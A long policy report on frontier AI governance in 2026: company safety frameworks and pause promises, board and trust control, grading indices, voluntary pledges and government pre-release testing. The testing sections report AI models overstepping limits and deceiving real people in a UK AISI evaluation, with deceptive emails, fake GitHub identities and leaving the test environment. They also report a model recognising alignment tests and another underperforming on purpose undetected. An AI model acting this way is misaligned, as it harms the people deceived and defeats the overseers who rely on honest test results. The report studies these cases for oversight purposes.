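Anthropic's policy used to be simpler. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. In October 2024 it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A footnote allowed one exception: Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

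On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and split it in two. It now has a list of things it expects to do whatever happens elsewhere, and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, of which it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to delay survives in two situations, and both concern models powerful enough to cross the threshold for automating AI research:

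- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic and one rival are both a few months away from such a model, and the rival's protections are poor, neither promise applies. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises do not cover, but it has not bound itself to do so. The commercial pressure to continue would also be greatest in this case. The old promise covered it, although the footnote would have let Anthropic relax the protections that promise required.

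Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is good when applied to misuse, because a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can go to a laxer company. It is weaker for accidents that begin inside a developer. A pause at Anthropic might prevent one of its models from sabotaging the company's own research, whatever its rivals do.

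OpenAI and Google made smaller changes to their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version still requires a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's first framework, of May 2024, mentioned putting development or deployment on hold if safeguards were not ready. The 2026 version refers to a "response plan" and lets Google consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected.

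Eight companies' safety policies still include conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. But the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

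The criticism is strongest on timing. A company sets a threshold in advance so that it will stop later, even when stopping has become expensive. If the company can rewrite the threshold as its models approach it, outsiders cannot count on the company to stop. Clauses about rivals add another problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies that measure risk against one another can all lower their standards together. One company relaxes its standards because its rival's are lax, and the rival then cites the new, lower standard. OpenAI's rule that it must keep higher standards than the rival slows this process but does not prevent it.

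In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly, kept a public log and acted before the promise came due. Leaving the text alone while privately expecting to break the promise would have been worse. Written promises also don't predict very well which companies will slow down. OpenAI held Astra back in August 2026, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed a training run.

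### Who can stop a release

Since executives make the ordinary decisions, much depends on who can overrule or replace them. The three companies differ more on this than they do in their frameworks.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company. Anthropic described the Trust's powers in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, which Fortune examined that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The founders lose it only if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The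 Trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

The Trust has less say over any particular model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and inform the Trust and the board afterwards. The Trust can then demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. The Trust has something like a veto only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals pose much the same risk anyway. In that case, both the Trust and the board must approve the report. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument relies heavily on that claim.

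In any other case, the Trust could stop a product launch only through the directors it elects, who could overrule or replace the chief executive. This process would be slow. Public shareholders will also have almost no power to stop a launch. They will find it hard to force one too, which is an advantage for anyone worried about investors demanding faster releases.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation controls the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring in return for commitments to protect the charity's mission. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the terms in a statement of no objection. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security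 Committee can order protective measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is the strongest check of the three companies, because a named committee can stop a model and the attorneys general can enforce the arrangement. It has two weaknesses. First, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, although OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two would not. Second, the attorneys general can enforce promises about who decides, but they probably lack the technical staff to challenge a decision about a particular model.

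OpenAI's history also shows that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the formal power to make. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A committee that blocked an important release might face a similar revolt.

Google has no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose shareholders elect its board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The board could replace the chief executive or order management to withhold a model, and the founders could replace the board. But the directors' duty is to the company and its shareholders, and a frontier model is one of the company's many products. The Future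 of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google's commitments on board oversight under the White House accord are voluntary. Alphabet does have one practical advantage in its advertising profits, which make it less dependent on the success of any one model.

### Two attempts to grade the companies

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. For each of the 780 judgements, the researchers recorded a score, the passage it was based on and their reasoning.

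Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

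Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores on such a scale are unsurprising, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. They therefore calculated a fairer target by combining the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. The difference was largest in governance, where the combined best was 75% and the median 20%. Companies can improve their governance without advances in the science of AI, for example by appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor.

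The scores cover documents from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite would probably lose points for its weaker promise to pause and gain some for its risk reports and outside reviews, but it is unclear which effect would be larger.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers company practice more broadly. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- on "existential safety",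 which concerns plans for keeping control of far more powerful AI.

The experts chose their own weightings, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. The institute also campaigns on AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A panel chosen by an organisation less concerned about AI risk might well have given higher grades, though that does not make these grades wrong.

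Anthropic's first place in both exercises is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on what companies publish. A careful company that discloses little will score badly. A company can also raise its SaferAI score by adding clauses to a document, even if its engineers change nothing, and Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Companies can also take precautions that a reader of their frameworks would not have predicted. OpenAI, for example, paused training for two weeks after a break-in, not after a threshold was crossed.

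Even detailed disclosures are a company's own account, which it can revise. In the three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected some health results in the system card, removed a chart it considered confusing and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. These changes improved the card, but anyone who had relied on the first version had less accurate information.

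Outsiders can also struggle to tell whether a company has kept its word. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In August OpenAI's account conflicted with press reporting about whether its team that assesses catastrophic risks still existed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI insisted that it remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive responsible for providing enough resources but sets no minimum number of staff, so OpenAI could shrink the team considerably without breaking any specific rule.

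## Voluntary pledges to governments and how far they are kept

A company can rewrite its own safety framework without anyone's permission, but a promise to a government is more awkward to withdraw because officials have a record of it and journalists remember it. Frontier developers have made several such promises since 2023, and there is some evidence of how far they have kept them.

### Why both sides want pledges

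Governments like pledges partly because they are quick, since a pledge needs only the agreement of its signatories and not a legislative majority. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, took about two months to negotiate. The talks began after King Charles III invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland, and by early December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had all accepted the principles. California, by contrast, passed a frontier AI law only on its second attempt, after the first bill was vetoed.

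A pledge may also be all that a government can get. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a Congress at an impasse and a president who opposes federal AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on the subject.

Pledges also help when governments lack expertise. Officials who do not yet know what a good safety test looks like can name a goal and let companies try different methods. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list this flexibility among the advantages of voluntary measures, along with the chance for a company to follow the same practices in several countries.

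A pledge is a fairly easy way for companies to reassure the public. It can also weaken the case for a law, since legislators can wait to see whether the pledge works. And a company that already spends heavily on safety would like its rivals to bear the same costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "We all need to work together" after signing the White House accord in September 2026. But a pledge without penalties is a poor way to bind rivals, because a rival can sign it, skimp on safety and keep its advantage.

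### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Two of the promises concerned safety. The companies would pay people to attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two more concerned security. The companies would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining four were meant to earn public trust. The companies would help people recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

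The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release many other models without the promises applying. The September version instead covered models more powerful overall than the company's own best model. The signers intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

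At least a dozen companies have published frameworks, but the promise to stop has held up less well. Anthropic's 2026 policy promises a delay in only two situations, both dependent on its rivals' actions, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds. No one is responsible for settling such disagreements.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

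Wang and colleagues checked how far each company had kept its promises to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

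The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Coin tosses would agree about half the time, so the scoring depended a good deal on judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the promises. For example, the companies committed "generally" to "protecting children", which could mean blocking the creation of abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

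The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The overall average is a poor guide to frontier developers because it includes companies such as Palantir that mostly do not train frontier models.

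The promise to identify AI-made audio and images scored highest, at 92%. That score is partly inflated because companies with no audio or image models received the points automatically, but the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which is unsurprising because this also advertises the models.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, for which eleven received no points and none received full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores of individual companies. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models. They were also the only two whose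 red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed public description might help someone steal them. But the scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. For example, Meta earned its child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

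A year after the first pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. This gives some support to the similar findings that Wang and colleagues later reached by a different method.

It is harder to know whether the pledge changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, even though both groups had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the pledge mostly described what these leading companies were already doing. The researchers recommend that future signers publish a report after six months listing what they did for each promise, which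 would help separate new behaviour from old. The White House set up no such monitoring in 2023.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time.

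Each company made four commitments:

1. It will have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend) and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. It will give its own oversight staff enough authority to check that the controls work.
3. It will have an independent external auditor assess the controls.
4. It will set up a committee of its board to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

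The accord includes no penalties, but it contains the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

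The commitments cover how companies organise themselves, whereas the 2023 promises mostly covered particular tasks such as red-teaming. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor or formed a committee. It is much harder to judge whether its controls are "robust", and the accord does not define the word.

Trump also promised to appoint people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The result was the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work, until mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. The task force also told companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence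 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on five steps. Stan (2026) lists the steps in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the right-hand column below adds what each step leaves undecided.

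| Deadline | Step | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
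| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | Whether anyone outside will learn its conclusions |

The last step is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The timing is also odd, because a company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have a month before the committee reviews its compliance, and the auditor would struggle to examine a frontier developer in that time. The first review may therefore rely almost entirely on what the company's own staff report.

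Even so, these dates are an improvement on 2023. By February it should be clear which companies have an auditor.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, President Macron of France persuaded a different group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as the first signers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows that Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day. Its list of companies omits Japan's Sakana AI, which was on the first list.

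Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not. Neither China nor the United States signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The Paris Call is broader than the accord. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover models that a company never releases. The signers, including governments, commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though this promise means little in a country without such standards.

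Other parts of the declaration are weaker. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could argue that continuing to refuse it is consistent with its existing practices. The signers also see value in warning one another faster about incidents, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and points out that the signers agreed on no common limits to risk.

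### Whether the accord makes companies accountable

The accord requires a company's managers and safety staff to justify their conduct to an external auditor and a committee of the board, but both work for the company. None of the five December steps requires the company to give the auditor's report to the task force, Congress or the public. The task force can ask questions, and companies would probably answer, but they have not clearly promised to.

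The auditor and the board committee also serve as the judges. How much this adds depends on the company. OpenAI's foundation already has a committee that can halt a release, so a second one would change little. Google could gain more, since outsiders have been unable to tell which of its bodies could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors, so a board committee would have trouble resisting him for long. Whether auditors can judge honestly the companies that pay them is a question about private auditing in general.

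Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Bad publicity could still count as a sanction under Bovens's definition of accountability, but the press would have to learn of a failed audit to report it. A failed audit kept private might therefore have no consequences beyond what the board chose to do.

Outside the accord, the government has other ways to press a company, such as slowing its permits or taking its contracts elsewhere, though the race with China makes such threats less credible. The law against deceiving customers might also apply to a company that advertised its compliance with the accord and did not comply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually brings such cases, but when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC.

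### The argument over self-policing

In the administration's view, companies know their models best and have seen that they must police themselves, and the security agencies can catch anyone who misuses the models. Trump told reporters that frontier models are "very complex" and that it is hard for anyone to come in from outside and examine them. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said there is no second place in the race with China.

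Some outside experts are sympathetic to the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that innovation includes better safety methods. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

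Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to placing "so much faith in self-policing" after a summer in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. Alex Pascal, co-author of the proposal for publicly owned AI, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

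OpenAI's conduct supports both sides. The day before the accord, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. But *The New York Times* reported that the company had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pushed for faster testing. If both accounts are right, each outcome depended on who won an argument inside the company. Self-policing cannot remove that problem, though a strong board committee might reduce it.

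Trump's point about complexity is true, but it also weakens the case for the accord. If outsiders cannot understand a frontier model, an external auditor cannot either, and the third commitment is meaningless. But if a competent auditor can understand one, a competent government tester can too. The better argument for the accord is that Congress has passed nothing, and a weak arrangement that starts in December is preferable to a strong one that may never arrive. That argument holds as long as Congress does not treat the accord as a reason to keep waiting.

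Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes legally required government testing of the most advanced models before release. Such a rule would first affect developers whose models are ahead of Microsoft's, although Microsoft owns a large stake in one of them, OpenAI, and would share the cost.

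## Government testing of models before release

Microsoft's proposal would turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. CAISI and UK AISI already test frontier models, often before release, but each developer chooses whether to hand over a model and what to do about the findings.

### From agreement to result

In the United States, government testing starts with an agreement between CAISI and a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its release, and can do research with the developer. NIST's announcement of the May agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions no duty to submit a particular model and no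 penalty for withholding one.

The developer then supplies the model, often with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what it can do.

Testers can also attack a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released it in June 2026. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

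Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements allow work in classified facilities, which helps with subjects such as nuclear weapons. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, some of them on models not yet released.

The results go to officials and the developer, and the public sees only what either of them chooses to publish. CAISI hopes the results will lead to "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer free to retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or do nothing.

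*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarises results that UK AISI published from tests it ran in July 2026. The institute tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and of Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had already released to selected partners. The testers deliberately gave both models internet access and turned off the classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They tricked people who maintain real software, sent deceptive emails and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

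The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the count is poor evidence that Mythos 5 is eight times worse than Sol. Its researchers still don't fully understand why the models left the test environment for real targets. They are building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

Government testing before release provides a skilled outside evaluator, which most arrangements for governing frontier AI lack. But no law requires the developer to explain itself to that evaluator, and a bad result may have no consequences.

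### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

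Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides then choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. A bank or a water company, for example, could look for flaws in its own systems before attackers had the same tool. Partners receive the model only after the government's access period, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

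The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements, which concern national security in general. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the order. A week later, Dario Amodei argued that the order should require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cyberattacks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The order also gives the main decision to an intelligence agency, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of several bodies that must be consulted.

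Trump's order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use the order as a legal basis for making a developer wait for approval, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

The 30-day period was a compromise. According to The Record, an earlier version that the White House scrapped in May had a 90-day review, and industry leaders reportedly wanted 14 days. A source told Axios that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured both the shorter period and the voluntary design despite opposition from people who wanted mandatory testing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

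There is a reasonable case against a 90-day review. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, it would use up roughly half the time defenders have to prepare. Thirty days is also not trivial by industry standards, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have Critical cyber abilities.

A developer can refuse to take part without breaking any law. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that refusing may make it harder to win government contracts, get federal help with cybersecurity or become a trusted partner. A company that sells to the government may therefore have little practical choice.

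### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House then declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. However, an official told Axios that the government does not share every unclassified document with the public (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

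On 4 August White House staff went through the framework's text with invited companies. Nolan pieced together part of it from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers a model if it is closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible, which officials from several agencies review. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it. If Nolan's account is right, the framework restricts internal deployment, at least for a month, which few other rules do.

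Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which is odd because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The framework could cover American open models, but it could do little about the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, since their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. Some people who work with open models also fear that the exclusion may lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

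Twenty-eight organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. The signers included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the review works in practice. They argued that a text known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller developers and invites regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Congress was also writing AI legislation without knowing how the government's own system worked.

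The letter has not succeeded so far. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project also sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

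Some of this secrecy is defensible. A published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the rules about who reviews a model, how long they have and what happens if they find a danger. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the government and the companies are following the framework.

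### Access and time

Testers depend on the developer's goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined, and British officials had no legal way to insist on access. The institute has since reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

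Several proposals would make the government's access to models more dependable. In June Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the US government early access to the company's most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with evaluators, and a large amount of computing power, but Anthropic can withdraw this offer. OpenAI wants Congress to make testing compulsory and to give CAISI its own access to classified computers. Amodei's November plan would place evaluators inside the companies.

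Even if governments could compel access to models, they would still have to decide when to test them. Testing an earlier version leaves more time for repairs, but further training can change the model's behaviour, so the results may not hold for the final product. Testing a nearly finished model reduces that risk, but a serious problem found a few days before launch is expensive to fix. Evaluators inside a company could avoid much of this dilemma by following a model through training. They would also see models that the company uses internally, while a test just before public release would come after that use had begun.

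### Secret results

CAISI no longer publishes its research, and it now has staff who report to the White House, according to ABC News. The arrangement gives senior officials quick access to the findings. But a president who has promised never to stifle the industry may not want to hear that its best new model is unsafe, and these staff would find it hard to publish such a result if the White House objected.

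Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would have a civilian-led body oversee frontier AI. She told reporters that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". OpenAI proposes that developers publish the government's findings along with their own responses. OpenAI's proposal seems easier to reconcile with national security, because a summary could include the finding that a model gives substantial help with a type of attack without describing the attack. But if the developer writes the summary, the testers need a right to correct it.

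### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also be misleading. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that the early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the model behaved differently, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a clean result overstates how safe it will be in ordinary use. A model might also hide an ability by underperforming, as OpenAI's testers got Astra to do without detection.

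One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can affect people outside the test. In UK AISI's July evaluation, the models had a real internet connection, so their deception reached real people. A convincing imitation of the internet would be safer, but it takes much more work to build, and a capable model may still notice what is missing.

Another remedy is to rely less on a single test. CAISI's agreements already allow it to assess models after release. OpenAI proposes that independent assessors periodically examine how a developer uses its models internally and how well it monitors them. A model is less likely to treat months of ordinary work as a test, though assessors would discover some failures only after they happen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends strengthening the June order on the principle that verifiable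 evidence should replace "institutional faith".

### Who can stop a release

CAISI and UK AISI cannot block a model, whatever they find. But in June 2026, another part of the US government forced a model off the market three days after its release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the shutdown affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos.

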